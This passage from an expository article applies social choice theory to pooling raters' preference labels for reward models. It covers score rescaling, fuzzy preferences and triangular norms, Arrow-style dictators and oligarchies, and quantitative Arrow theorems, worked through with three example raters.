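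Harsanyi's theorem is also difficult to apply to labels because raters who mark a response "much better" report the strength of a preference, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) describes Harvey's parallel theorem from 1999, which gives a weighted sum of utilities based on strength of preference. The paper proves that if both theorems hold, the two kinds of utility must coincide for every individual.

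Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi's theorem in another way. They assume that outcomes without risk should be ranked by the sum of people's utilities, and that this ranking can be extended to gambles in line with Harsanyi's conditions. Anyone who accepts those conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum, though even this defence does not determine the weights.

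### One rater who uses the whole scale

Ana and Ben gave scores only between 4 and 6, while Chloe's ranged from 0 to 10. Without Chloe, the totals would be 11 for B, 10 for A and 9 for C. Adding her scores reverses this order, so the final ranking matches hers.

This would have happened whatever Ana and Ben thought of the responses. Two raters who stay between 4 and 6 can together put one response at most four points ahead of another, and Chloe separates every two responses by at least five. Her order therefore prevails as long as all three keep to these habits. (She still isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, since Ana and Ben could have used more of the scale.)

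The total could still be right. Suppose the prompt is a medical question and only Chloe has the illness. The choice of response may then matter five times as much to her as to Ana or Ben, which would make her scores accurate. But the same nine scores could also arise because she simply likes to use round numbers and extremes, and then the total gives her five times the others' weight for no good reason.

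One remedy is to stretch or shrink each rater's scores so that they run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − rater's lowest score) / (rater's highest score − rater's lowest score)

Ana's range is two points, so her 6, 5 and 4 become 1, 0.5 and 0. Chloe's range is ten points, but her scores end up with the same spacing.

| Rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
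| Chloe | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All three responses now tie. The Borda count gives the same result because each rater's middle response is exactly halfway between the best and the worst. The two methods can disagree, though. If Chloe had scored A at 9 instead of 5, A's rescaled score from Chloe would be 0.9 and A would win with a total of 1.9, while the Borda count would still be tied.

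### The case for and against rescaling

Economists call the rule that adds rescaled scores "relative utilitarianism". Its main attraction is that no rater gains influence merely by using more of the scale, because the gap between her highest and lowest scores always counts as one point, whatever zero and unit she used. Brandl and Brandt report that Dhillon and Mertens derived the rule in 1999 from conditions that include a weakened form of independence.

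The rule violates Arrow's own version of independence. Suppose Ana lowers her score for C from 4 to 0 and nobody changes anything else. Her rescaled score for B rises from 0.5 to 0.83, because 5 is now much closer to the top of her range than to the bottom. B's total becomes 1.83 and A's stays at 1.5, so B now beats A, even though no rater has changed their score for either response and Ana prefers A. With raw totals, A would still lead B by 15 to 11.

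Giving up independence is a smaller loss for a developer than it might seem, because ordinary Bradley–Terry training already violates it. The more practical problem is that a rater's range depends on which responses she happens to see. If Ana had read a fourth response and given it 0, B would have risen relative to A in the same way.

When raters see only two responses to each prompt, rescaling each prompt's scores separately discards how strongly they preferred one response. The preferred response always gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding the scores is the same as taking a majority vote. To keep the strengths, a developer could calculate each rater's range from all her labels, but this assumes that the raters saw comparable sets of responses. If a rater happened to see only good responses, her range would be narrow because the responses were similar in quality, and rescaling would exaggerate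 the differences between them.

Rescaling also removes real differences in how much raters care. If Chloe is the patient in the medical example, it shrinks her preference to the same size as those of two people with little at stake. A rater who finds three responses almost identical might score them 5, 5 and 6. After rescaling, her one-point preference, which may be a slip, counts as much as Chloe's ten-point gap. If that rater had scored all three at 5, the formula would divide by zero, and she would have to be left out.

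The developer can instead have every rater score the same two reference responses, one clearly poor and one clearly good, and then set the poor one to 0 and the good one to 1 on each rater's scale. Suppose Ana and Ben score the references 3 and 7, while Chloe scores them 0 and 10. Ana's scores for A, B and C become 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, Ben's become 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, and Chloe's become 0.5, 0 and 1. The totals are 1.5 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.75 for C. The totals still follow Chloe's order, but her range is now twice the others' instead of five times, because rescaling removed the part of the difference that came from Ana and Ben's narrow use of the scale.

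*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) gives some theoretical support to this approach. The paper assumes that everyone prefers one particular gamble to another, and uses the two to set the zero and unit of each person's utilities. It also assumes that if two separate groups both favour one option over another, the combined group does too, and that its preference is strict if either group's is. With at least four people and sufficiently varied preferences, the pooled utility must then be a positively weighted average of the individual utilities. Each person's weight can depend on her own preferences but not on anyone else's.

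This result is compatible with Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem, despite appearing to contradict it, because it excludes anyone who doesn't prefer the first reference gamble to the second. It also doesn't require Arrow's independence, since the comparison between A and B depends on how far apart each rater puts the references.

Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one does not determine the weights. One permissible choice is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, which the paper derives by adding equal treatment and a weak independence condition. Another is to give everyone the same weight on the reference scale. This treats the gap between the poor response and the good one as equally important to every rater, which we cannot confirm from the scores.

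## Degrees of preference between 0 and 1

A score applies to a single response, and adding scores requires one rater's points to be comparable with another's. A separate line of research instead assigns each pair of responses a number R(A,B), the degree from 0 to 1 to which A is at least as good as B. Mathematicians call such preferences fuzzy, and since the 1980s economists have studied whether pooling them avoids Arrow's dictator. It does so only under some definitions of a consistent graded preference.

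### What a degree means

Every pair of responses has two degrees, R(A,B) and R(B,A). If a rater simply prefers A, the degrees are 1 and 0. If she is indifferent, both are 1, because each response is at least as good as the other. Degrees of 1 and 0.8 describe a rater who is sure that A is at least as good as B and thinks B comes close. A developer could record "slightly better" as 1 and 0.8, and "much better" as 1 and 0, though the choice of 0.8 would be arbitrary.

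Scores for three responses always imply an order. Degrees are assigned pair by pair, so nothing guarantees that they fit together.

A degree also differs from a choice probability, which is how often a rater would pick A if she faced the same choice many times. A rater who finds A marginally better might pick it every time, so her choice probability for A would be 1 even though her R(B,A) is 0.8. An indifferent rater picks each response half the time, but both her degrees are 1, so the degrees for a pair need not add up to 1 as choice probabilities do.

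In *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, Duddy and Piggins (2016) read a degree as the extent to which a claim is true. On this reading, a pooled R(A,B) of 2/3 means that "A is at least as good as B" is neither true nor false for the group.

### A rule for combining degrees

To apply transitivity to degrees, we need to know how strongly two premises, one about A and B and one about B and C, together support the conclusion that A is at least as good as C. A triangular norm is a function T that combines two degrees into one for this purpose, and transitivity becomes

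R(A,C) ≥ T(R(A,B), R(B,C))

for every three responses. A norm must satisfy four conditions. The order of the two degrees makes no difference, and neither does the grouping when there are three. Raising one degree never lowers the result. Combining any degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. All norms therefore agree when every degree is 0 or 1, and they reduce to ordinary transitivity.

Norms differ a good deal for degrees between 0 and 1. Some have a zero divisor, which is a degree above 0 that gives 0 when combined with some other degree above 0.

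| Norm | T(a,b) | 2/3 with 2/3 | 0.4 with 0.5 | Zero divisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of a and b | 2/3 | 0.4 | none |
| Product | a × b | 4/9 | 0.2 | none |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 1/3 | 0 | every degree between 0 and 1 |

The minimum norm is the strictest of the three because it requires the conclusion to be at least as true as the weaker premise. Under the Łukasiewicz norm, the conclusion can fall short of full truth by as much as the two premises do combined. Two half-true premises therefore place no requirement on the conclusion.

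### Averaging Ana, Ben and Chloe

The simplest way to pool degrees is to average them. Gibilisco et al. (2014), in *Arrow and the Aggregation of Fuzzy Preferences*, credit Skala with proposing this rule in 1978. When raters supply plain rankings without ties, the average is the share of raters who prefer one response to the other.

Ana and Chloe prefer A to B, so R(A,B) is 2/3. Ana and Ben prefer B to C, so R(B,C) is also 2/3. Only Ana prefers A to C, so R(A,C) is 1/3. The minimum norm requires R(A,C) to be at least 2/3 and the product norm requires at least 4/9, so the average fails both. The Łukasiewicz norm requires at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which the average meets exactly.

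Averaging always passes the Łukasiewicz test if the raters do. For each rater i,

Rᵢ(A,C) ≥ Rᵢ(A,B) + Rᵢ(B,C) − 1

Adding these inequalities for all n raters and dividing by n gives

R(A,C) ≥ R(A,B) + R(B,C) − 1

where R is now the average. An average of degrees cannot be below 0 either, which completes the proof. It works because the inequality contains only sums. With the minimum norm, the same steps show that R(A,C) is at least the average of the raters' separate minimums, and this can be smaller than the minimum of the averages. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the separate minimums are 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 1/3, while the minimum of the averages is 2/3.

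There is a rule that treats raters equally, respects unanimity and compares A with B using only the raters' degrees for A and B. Its result is Łukasiewicz-transitive for every profile, and no rater is a dictator.

However, the majority cycle remains. The group favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 2/3 to 1/3. These preferences still count as transitive under the lenient Łukasiewicz norm, but only just. If the two opposing degrees for each pair add up to 1, transitivity under this norm means that the three degrees around such a cycle total at most 2, and here they total exactly 2.

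A rule of this kind must produce intermediate degrees for some profiles, even if every rater supplies a plain ranking. *Decomposition and Arrow-Like Aggregation of Fuzzy Preferences* (2020) explains that Arrow's theorem would otherwise apply. According to Banerjee, whose own theorem is discussed below, Bhaskar Dutta showed in 1987 that if graded pooled preferences must lead to definite choices, there is again a dictator under certain conditions.

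The proof also works for weighted averages. If Ana's preference has a weight of 0.98 and each of the others has 0.01, the pooled preference still satisfies the Łukasiewicz norm, but it favors whichever response Ana clearly prefers, so the norm makes fair pooling possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### When is one response strictly better?

A dictator is a rater whose strict preferences prevail, so any theorem about dictators needs a definition of strict preference. For plain preferences, A is strictly better than B if R(A,B) is 1 and R(B,A) is 0. For graded preferences, economists have proposed several formulas for P(A,B), the degree to which A is strictly better. The table applies three of them to a rater who slightly prefers A and to the average for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

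| Formula for P(A,B) | Slight preference: R(A,B) = 1, R(B,A) = 0.8 | Average: R(A,B) = 2/3, R(B,A) = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta: R(A,B) if it exceeds R(B,A), otherwise 0 | P(A,B) = 1, P(B,A) = 0 | P(A,B) = 2/3, P(B,A) = 0 |
| Banerjee: 1 − R(B,A) | P(A,B) = 0.2, P(B,A) = 0 | P(A,B) = 2/3, P(B,A) = 1/3 |
| Richardson: R(A,B) − R(B,A) if positive, otherwise 0 | P(A,B) = 0.2, P(B,A) = 0 | P(A,B) = 1/3, P(B,A) = 0 |

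Dutta's 1987 results came first. He required R(A,B) + R(B,A) to be at least 1, a condition we can call weak completeness. He found that under the minimum norm, independence and a Pareto condition lead to an oligarchy like the ones Gibbard found, but not necessarily to a dictator. Under the Łukasiewicz norm, even the oligarchy can be avoided.

One of Dutta's rules, which Gibilisco et al. list, shows how this is possible under the minimum norm. R(A,B) is 1 if every rater considers A at least as good as B, and otherwise a fixed number β below 1. If β is at least 1/2, the rule is weakly complete. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, every comparison is disputed, so all the degrees equal β and the three responses tie. With plain rankings, the rule always satisfies the minimum norm. If R(A,B) and R(B,C) are both 1, every rater considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, so R(A,C) is also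 1. Otherwise, R(A,C) only has to be at least β, and it always is because the rule never gives a lower degree. Any rater can block a strict pooled preference, so all of them are oligarchs.

Banerjee objected to Dutta's formula in *Fuzzy preferences and Arrow-type problems in social choice* (1994). If R(A,B) is 1 and R(B,A) is 0.8, the two responses are nearly tied, yet Dutta's formula makes A strictly better to degree 1. Banerjee's formula gives 0.2. Banerjee showed that this formula, together with independence and a Pareto condition, implies a dictator even under the Łukasiewicz norm.

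Whether a rule satisfies the Pareto condition depends on the formula for P. Banerjee requires the pooled P(A,B) to be at least as high as the lowest P(A,B) among the raters. Suppose all three raters have a plain preference for A over B. Dutta's rule then gives R(A,B) = 1 and R(B,A) = β. The rule meets the condition under Dutta's formula, which gives P(A,B) = 1, but violates it under Banerjee's, which gives P(A,B) = 1 − β.

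Banerjee also stated weak completeness as the condition, but the derivation of the formula needs a stronger one. One premise is that if R(B,A) is below 1, then A is strictly better than B to some degree. Another is that two responses cannot each be strictly better than the other. If both R(A,B) and R(B,A) were below 1, the first premise would make each response strictly better than the other, contradicting the second. So at least one of the two degrees must equal 1, a condition we can call strong completeness.

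Averages usually violate this condition, and Banerjee's formula then gives strange results. In the table, it makes A strictly better than B to degree 2/3 and B strictly better than A to degree 1/3. Banerjee defines a dictator as someone whose strict preference always makes the pooled P positive. Under averaging, any rater who has a plain preference for A keeps R(B,A) below 1, which makes P(A,B) positive. All three raters would therefore be dictators, so the formula does not suit averaged preferences.

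Richardson pointed out the hidden condition, strong completeness, in 1998. Without it, Banerjee's other premises lead to the formula in the last row of the table, and non-dictatorial pooling is again possible under the Łukasiewicz norm. Averaging is an example, because Ana's preference for A over C loses by 1/3 to 2/3. Richardson found that with strong completeness there is a dictator under a wide range of formulas for strict preference, including Dutta's, no matter how weak the transitivity condition is.

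### Why zero divisors matter

*Arrow's theorem and max-star transitivity* (Duddy, Perote-Pena and Piggins, 2009; journal version 2011) considers all norms rather than particular ones. It proves that non-dictatorial pooling is possible exactly when the norm has a zero divisor. Its unanimity condition requires that if every rater gives R(A,B) the same value, the pooled R(A,B) has that value too. Its independence condition is stricter than usual, since the pooled R(A,B) can depend only on the raters' own R(A,B) and not on their R(B,A). Averaging satisfies both conditions. The possibility result does not require strong completeness, so both R(A,B) and R(B,A) may be below 1.

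A proof in Duddy and Piggins's 2016 paper shows what zero divisors do. The paper assumes that raters give plain rankings and uses the ordinary independence condition. In this paper, if every rater strictly prefers A to B, the pooled R(A,B) is 1 and R(B,A) is 0.

When all three raters prefer A to B, P(B,A) is 0. If Ana, Ben and Chloe then switch to B one after another, P(B,A) ends at 1, so someone's switch must have lifted it above 0. Suppose it was Ben's. Independence and the Pareto condition make the rule treat every pair of responses alike, by an argument similar to the first half of the proof of Arrow's theorem. So if only Ana prefers one response to another, the pooled strict degree of preference for it is 0, and if Ana and Ben both prefer it, that degree is positive.

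Now take a new profile. Ana puts both A and B above C, Ben ranks them A, C, B, and Chloe puts C above both A and B. Ana and Ben prefer A to C, so P(A,C) is positive. Only Ana prefers B to C, so P(B,C) is 0. The pooled strict preference must be transitive, so

0 = P(B,C) ≥ T(P(B,A), P(A,C))

If the norm has no zero divisor, P(B,A) must be 0. The profile does not fix how Ana and Chloe compare A with B, so Ben can stop the group from preferring B to A to any degree, whatever they think. If the norm has a zero divisor, the inequality only rules out P(B,A) = 1. Ben can then stop the group from fully preferring B to A, but not from partly preferring it.

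Duddy and Piggins show that if R is also transitive and the norm has no zero divisor, a rater with this veto who prefers A to B forces R(B,A) to 0. Two raters with the veto who disagreed about A and B would force both R(A,B) and R(B,A) to 0, but weak completeness requires these values to add up to at least 1. So only one rater can have the veto, and she is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Under the Łukasiewicz norm, by contrast, averaging plain rankings meets the same conditions and treats all raters equally.

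This result does not apply to Dutta's rule, although the minimum norm has no zero divisor, because the rule violates Duddy and Piggins's Pareto condition. When everyone prefers A to B, the condition requires R(B,A) to be 0, but Dutta's rule leaves it at β.

A rule without a dictator can still be a poor one. Duddy and Piggins (2009), in *Many-valued judgment aggregation*, study graded judgments about whether claims are true and give a rule that works for any norm with a zero divisor. The rule fixes a degree z that gives 0 when the norm combines it with itself, then sets the pooled degree to the median of z, the raters' highest degree and their lowest. We can apply it to preferences by treating each comparison as a claim and transitivity as an inference from two claims to a third. Under the Łukasiewicz norm z can be 1/2, and Ana, Ben and Chloe's disagreements then make every pooled degree 1/2.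 But if 999 raters preferred A to B and one preferred B to A, the pooled degrees for A over B and B over A would still both be 1/2, which is a tie.

### When one direction must be fully true

Raventós-Pujol (2021) concludes in *Fuzzy Arrovian Theorems when preferences are complete* that independence and weak Pareto imply a dictator under any norm, including the Łukasiewicz norm. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion, but the theorem requires both the raters' preferences and the pooled preference to be strongly complete. Averaging is not a counterexample, because an average of 2/3 in one direction and 1/3 in the other is not strongly complete.

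If raters supply plain rankings, the result follows from Arrow's theorem in a few lines. We can rank A at least as high as B whenever the pooled R(A,B) is 1. Strong completeness ensures that this ranking covers every pair. The ranking is transitive because every norm gives 1 when it combines 1 with 1. If R(A,B) and R(B,C) are both 1, R(A,C) must therefore be 1. The pooled degrees thus contain an ordinary ranking that meets Arrow's conditions, so one rater is a dictator. The degrees in the other direction, such as R(B,A) = 0.8, only show how close the two responses are.

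Raventós-Pujol's further claim, that there is a dictator even when the raters' own preferences are graded, is too strong for the minimum norm. One counterexample is a rule that follows Ana whenever her preference is absolute, with degrees of 1 and 0, and otherwise follows Ben's ranking. Under the minimum norm, Ana's absolute preferences sort the responses into tiers, because if she holds B at least as good as A to some positive degree, and C at least as good as B to some positive degree, then she also holds C at least as good as A to some positive degree. Ben orders the responses within each tier, so the result is always a ranking. The rule uses only the degrees for the two responses it compares, and it respects unanimous strict preferences. Neither rater is a dictator, since Ben can overrule Ana's slight preferences and she can overrule him with her absolute ones.

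The proof has a gap where it replaces slight preferences with absolute ones and relies on independence to keep the pooled order the same, because the paper defines independence only for profiles with identical degrees. The tier rule works for any norm without a zero divisor. It fails under the Łukasiewicz norm, where Ana's R(B,A) and R(C,B) could both be 0.5 while her R(C,A) is 0, leaving no clear tiers. The claim might still be true under that norm, but this proof does not establish it.

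Scores from a shared scale offer another way to avoid a dictator. Suppose raters score from 0 to 10, and R(A,B) is 1 if a rater scores A at least as high as B and otherwise 1 minus a tenth of the gap. Ana's scores of 6, 5 and 4 give R(B,A) = 0.9, R(C,B) = 0.9 and R(C,A) = 0.8. These degrees are strongly complete and satisfy the Łukasiewicz norm. If the developer averages the three raters' scores and converts the averages in the same way, the pooled order is C, A, B, the same as for the totals. R(A,C) and R(B,A) are both 0.87, R(B,C) is 0.73, and the other three degrees are 1. The pooled preference is also strongly complete and satisfies the Łukasiewicz norm, and it has no dictator.

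This doesn't contradict even the secure part of the theorem, because the conversion cannot produce a plain ranking of three responses. A would have to be ten points above B and B ten points above C, but the scale has only ten points. Unrestricted domain includes such rankings, which a shared score scale excludes. The method also assumes that a point means the same to every rater.

### Which conditions can pooled labels meet?

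Strong completeness is the easiest condition to rule out. If a degree is the share of raters who prefer one response to the other, it reaches 1 only when no rater disagrees. Weak completeness holds automatically, because the shares for the two responses add up to 1, or to more than 1 if ties count in both directions.

If the same people compare every pair and each of them is consistent, the Łukasiewicz norm is the natural standard for transitivity. Their average preferences always satisfy it, by the proof for averages, but can easily fail the minimum and product norms, as the running example shows.

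Preference datasets rarely have this structure. Suppose a developer collects only one label per pair. Ana chooses A over B, Ben chooses B over C, and Chloe chooses C over A. Then R(A,B) and R(B,C) are 1 and R(A,C) is 0, which violates transitivity under every norm, although all three raters are consistent. With many randomly assigned raters per pair, the shares would approach those of the whole population, and transitivity under the Łukasiewicz norm would again hold approximately.

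There is also a case for the Łukasiewicz norm as a standard of reasonableness. Duddy and Piggins report an objection by Dasgupta and Deb to the minimum norm when R must also satisfy weak completeness. Suppose B is fully preferred to C, so that R(B,C) is 1 and R(C,B) is 0, while R(A,B) is only 0.05. The minimum norm requires R(C,B) to be at least the smaller of R(C,A) and R(A,B), so R(C,A) must be 0. By weak completeness, R(A,C) is then 1. A very weak preference for A over B therefore forces a full preference for A over C. Under the Łukasiewicz norm, R(C,A) need only be 0.95 or less.

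However, because the norm is lenient, its guarantee weakens over long chains. If each of eleven responses is at least as good as the next to degree 0.9, the ten shortfalls of 0.1 add up to 1, and the norm guarantees nothing about how the first compares with the last.

A reward model goes beyond the shares, because it has to give every response a score. Its fitted choice probabilities satisfy the stricter product norm. If the Bradley–Terry chance of A over B is p and that of B over C is q, the chance of A over C is

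pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The denominator is at most 1, so the result is at least pq. Ordinary training has no dictator because it does not satisfy independence. A lenient form of transitivity is not the reason, since the product norm has no zero divisor.

Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings show the difference. If Ben changes his ranking from B, C, A to B, A, C, the averaged R(A,B) stays at 2/3. But in a reward model with free scores, trained on all their comparisons, the predicted chance that A is preferred to B rises from 0.5 to about 0.61.

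## Dictator, almost-dictator and dominant rater

A dictator in Arrow's sense is a rater whose strict preferences always appear in the result, "irrespective of the profile", in the words of *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026). Other raters may decide between responses that she ranks equal, and the pooled preference may be much weaker than hers as long as it points the same way. If there is a single exception among millions of profiles, she is not a dictator.

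The term "almost-dictator" has no standard meaning in social choice theory. The nearest published term is Banerjee's "almost perfect dictator", which concerns only the strength of the pooled preference. Here an almost-dictator is a rater who dictates except in one limited respect, such as ties, strength or a small share of profiles. She may still be a dictator in Arrow's sense if the exception concerns ties or strength, but not if other raters can sometimes overrule her. (An almost decisive group, from the proof of Arrow's theorem, is something else: a group that wins when everyone outside it takes the opposite side.)

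A dominant rater has a weaker position than a dictator or an almost-dictator. Her preference prevails on the labels the developer collected, but with different labels it could have lost.

### Ties that the dictator leaves open

Arrow wrote that a dictator who is indifferent between two options will presumably "leave the choice up to some or all of the other members of society".

The number of pairs a dictator leaves undecided depends on the label format. Suppose Ana is the dictator and rates nine responses, which form 36 pairs. If she must rank them without ties, she decides all 36. If she scores them from 1 to 5, at least four pairs tie, because nine responses share five scores. With thumbs up or thumbs down, at least 16 pairs tie.

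Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, worked out who may settle such ties under Arrow's conditions. In their example, a company ranks four options, A, B, C and D. The chief executive's strict preferences always prevail. If she is indifferent between A and B, a junior executive chooses, and if he is indifferent too, A wins by default. If she is indifferent between C and D, the other employees take a majority vote.

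Some such chains of command don't work. The chief executive cannot have one person choose between A and B, another between B and C, and a third between A and C, because their choices could form a cycle. A majority vote over three options fails for the same reason.

According to Mossel and Tamuz, the rule for settling a dictator's ties must start from a fixed ranking of the options, which may itself contain ties. If this ranking ties only two options, any method may decide between them, including a vote. If it ties three or more, the rule must either leave them all tied or appoint a second dictator, whose own ties are subject to the same restrictions. The rule may even reverse the second dictator's ranking, because weak Pareto applies only when every rater, including Ana, has a strict preference. So a fixed ranking or a second dictator usually settles the first dictator's ties, rather than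 the group.

### How strong the pooled preference is

With graded preferences, a dictator can win every comparison and still get only a faint version of what she wants. Raventós-Pujol therefore gives two definitions, both in terms of P(A,B), the degree to which A is strictly better than B:

- Ana is a dictator if the pooled P(A,B) is above 0 whenever her own P(A,B) is above 0.
- Ana is a strong dictator if, for every level α from 0 up to but not including 1, the pooled P(A,B) is above α whenever her own is above α.

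The stronger definition requires the pooled preference to be always at least as strong as Ana's. A rule that copies her ranking but always gives the losing direction a degree of 0.9 makes her a dictator but not a strong one. If she fully prefers A to B, the pooled degrees are R(A,B) = 1 and R(B,A) = 0.9, so the pooled strict preference under Banerjee's formula is only 0.1. Raventós-Pujol asks why theorists attach so much importance to a degree being above 0, when it might be as small as 10^−50.

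Raventós-Pujol's theorem shows that a rule for a finite group has a dictator if it satisfies independence and weak Pareto, and a strong dictator if it also satisfies strong Pareto. Strong Pareto requires the pooled strict preference to be at least as strong as the weakest one among the raters. The rule with 0.9 violates strong Pareto because it returns 0.1 even when every rater fully prefers A.

Both results assume strong completeness, and neither holds in general when the raters' own preferences are graded. The counterexample from the discussion of degrees also satisfies strong Pareto. It follows Ana's absolute preferences and otherwise Ben's ranking. This makes Ana an almost-dictator with respect to strength, because Ben can overrule her slight preferences but not her absolute ones.

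If every rater gives a plain ranking, both results are sound. Suppose Ana is a dictator and prefers A to B. Choose a profile in which everyone prefers A to C and Ana places C between A and B, while the others compare A with B as they like. With Banerjee's formula, strong Pareto makes R(C,A) equal to 0. R(C,B) is 1, because Ana prefers C to B. Transitivity then gives

0 = R(C,A) ≥ T(R(C,B), R(B,A)) = T(1, R(B,A)) = R(B,A)

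So R(B,A) is 0 and the pooled preference for A over B is absolute, whatever the other raters prefer. By independence, this holds in every profile in which Ana prefers A to B.

Banerjee had earlier proposed three grades of dictator for the case where raters give plain rankings and only the pooled preference is graded. When the dictator prefers A to B, an ordinary dictator makes the pooled P(A,B) positive, an almost perfect dictator makes it at least α for any α below 1, and a perfect dictator makes it 1. Banerjee concluded that the dictator's power grows with the strength of the transitivity required. Transitivity under the Łukasiewicz norm implies an ordinary dictator, and transitivity under the minimum norm implies an almost perfect one. A perfect dictator follows from a stricter condition, that R(A,C) is at least the average of R(A,B) and R(B,C) whenever both are positive.

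These grades are flawed as stated. An almost perfect dictator is already perfect, because a number that is at least α for every α below 1 must be 1. Banerjee's example of a dictator who isn't perfect under the minimum norm also violates that norm. When raters disagree, the rule in the example gives degree β to the dictator's preference and 1 − β to the opposite one. If Ana is the dictator and ranks C, A, B, while Ben ranks B, C, A, then R(A,B) is β and R(B,C) is 1 − β. R(A,C) is 0 because both prefer C to A, but the minimum norm requires it to be at least the smaller of β and 1 − β.

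The example also lacks strong completeness, which Banerjee's formula requires. When that condition holds, the dictator is perfect under any norm, by the proof above, so stricter transitivity can't add to her power.

Duddy and Piggins's results, which don't rely on strong completeness, still support the general idea that consistency concentrates power. But the shift there is abrupt, from possible equality among raters under the Łukasiewicz norm to a full dictator under any norm without a zero divisor.

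### Exceptions on a small share of profiles

A rule can satisfy independence and unanimity without a dictator if it sometimes returns a cycle instead of an ordering. Arrow's theorem implies that such a rule returns a cycle on at least one profile. If ten raters each pick one of the six rankings of three responses at random, any given profile has a probability of 6^−10, or about 1.7 in 100 million. A developer could ignore cycles if they were that rare.

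*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2014) proves that adding raters cannot make the problem disappear. For a small number ε, consider a rule that satisfies independence and, for any two responses, ranks the first above the second with probability at least ε. If the rule's result matches any given rater's ranking, or the reverse of it, with probability at most 1 − ε, then the probability of a cycle is at least some positive number δ, which depends on ε but not on the number of raters.

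One almost-dictator of this kind is a rule for ten raters that follows Ana on each pair unless all nine others disagree with her about it. The probability that they overrule her on a given pair is 1 in 512. The rule returns her complete ranking on 99.4 per cent of profiles and a cycle on 0.19 per cent, about 112,000 times the minimum of 6^−10.

Mossel measures a rater's influence on a pair by the probability that she is pivotal. If two raters each have noticeable influence on different pairs, some combinations of their rankings produce a cycle, and these combinations aren't rare. If no rater has much influence on more than one pair, the rule cycles about as readily as majority voting does. With three raters, majority voting cycles on 12 of the 216 profiles without ties, or 5.6 per cent. In the remaining case, one rater has a large influence on at least two pairs, and either the rule is close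 to a dictatorship or cycles are again common enough to notice.

The theorem is less useful for numerical estimates. Mossel's formula for δ is e^(−C/ε^21), with an unspecified constant C. If C were 1 and ε were 0.1, this would exceed 6^−n only with more than 5 × 10^20 raters. An earlier theorem by Gil Kalai gives a much tighter bound, but it applies only to balanced rules, which put each response of a pair ahead exactly half the time. According to Mossel, Kalai's lower bound on the chance of a cycle is roughly proportional to the rule's distance from a dictatorship. The rule that nearly always follows Ana is balanced, and it cycles about a third as often as it departs from her ranking.

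Mossel has to exclude rules that almost always give the same answer. Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, explains that a rule can respect unanimity and rarely fail without being close to a dictatorship. For example, a rule could put A above B, B above C and A above C, and reverse one of these preferences only when every rater disagrees with it. With ten raters, this rule cycles on about one profile in 1,060, and with more raters it cycles even less often. No rater is close to being a dictator, because the raters' preferences rarely change the result.

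Filmus proves a similar theorem for raters who sort objects into categories. The rule decides on each object separately, and no category may end up empty. If there are more than two objects, the result almost always meets this condition, and no object nearly always lands in the same category, then the rule must be close to copying one rater, possibly with the category names swapped.

Reward models always produce an ordering, so the important question is how often they violate independence. Mossel and Tamuz report that a rule that always gives an ordering and satisfies independence on most profiles must agree with a dictatorship on most profiles. Bradley–Terry training with equal labels from every rater treats all raters alike and all responses alike, so it cannot be close to a dictatorship or to a constant answer. It must therefore violate independence on more than a tiny share of profiles.

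All of these shares depend on the assumption that raters choose their rankings independently. Mossel allows some rankings to be more common than others, provided that each is as common as its reverse, but real raters often share tastes. The InstructGPT contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time, whereas random raters would agree half the time. If Ana's nine colleagues shared a taste that differed from hers, they would overrule her on every pair where she disagreed with them, even though she would win 511 out of 512 comparisons if the raters chose at random.

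### Power shared among several raters

Gibbard's oligarchs share power by blocking one another. He thought this was a terrible way to govern a large group, and wrote that if everyone were an oligarch, decisions would be "paralyzed by the slightest controversy". Duddy and Piggins show that graded pooled preferences allow a much milder version of this arrangement.

In the paper, a rater has a veto if her preference for A over B always keeps the pooled P(B,A) below 1. The veto is strong if it forces P(B,A) to 0. An oligarchy is a group in which every member has a veto and, whenever all members strictly prefer A to B, the pooled strict preference for A over B is positive. The oligarchy is strong if all the vetoes are strong.

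Averaging plain rankings makes the whole group a weak oligarchy. With 10,000 raters, one dissenter lowers the pooled degree from 1 to 0.9999, which counts as a veto under the definition even though it doesn't block anything.

A strong oligarchy is the only oligarchy under its rule. If another oligarchy left out a strong member, its members could all prefer A to B while she vetoed A, and P(A,B) would have to be both positive and 0. Weak oligarchies can overlap. Duddy and Piggins describe a rule under which R(A,B) is 1 if everyone with a preference chooses A, an intermediate degree if at least half do, and 0 otherwise. If the raters are Ana, Ben and Chloe, any two of them form a weak oligarchy, so membership can mean no more than having an equal vote.

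*Sophisticated Preference Aggregation* (Sanver and Selçuk, 2007) describes the range from one dictator to equality among raters. Raters rank the options without ties, and the pooled preference gives each pair of options, A and B, weights that add up to 1. The paper's mild transitivity condition requires that if A has a weight of 1 against B, A does at least as well against C as B does.

They prove that a rule of this kind satisfies independence and the Pareto condition exactly when it comes from a suitable power distribution. A power distribution assigns each group of raters a power between 0 and 1, and the weight of A against B is the power of the group that prefers A. The powers of a group and of everyone outside it add up to 1, and a group never loses power by gaining members. Adding a group with power 0 to another group must also leave the other group's power unchanged.

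Three examples show the range:

- In a dictatorship, every group that includes Ana has power 1 and every other group has 0.
- In an oligarchy of Gibbard's kind, a group that contains all the oligarchs has power 1, a group with only some of them has 1/2, and a group with none has 0.
- With equal power, a group of two out of three raters has power 2/3.

A group's power need not equal the sum of its members' powers. For example, Ben and Chloe could each have a power of 0.1 alone but 0.5 together, which would leave Ana with 0.5. Majority voting among three raters is not a valid power distribution, because Ben and Chloe would each have no power alone but full power together.

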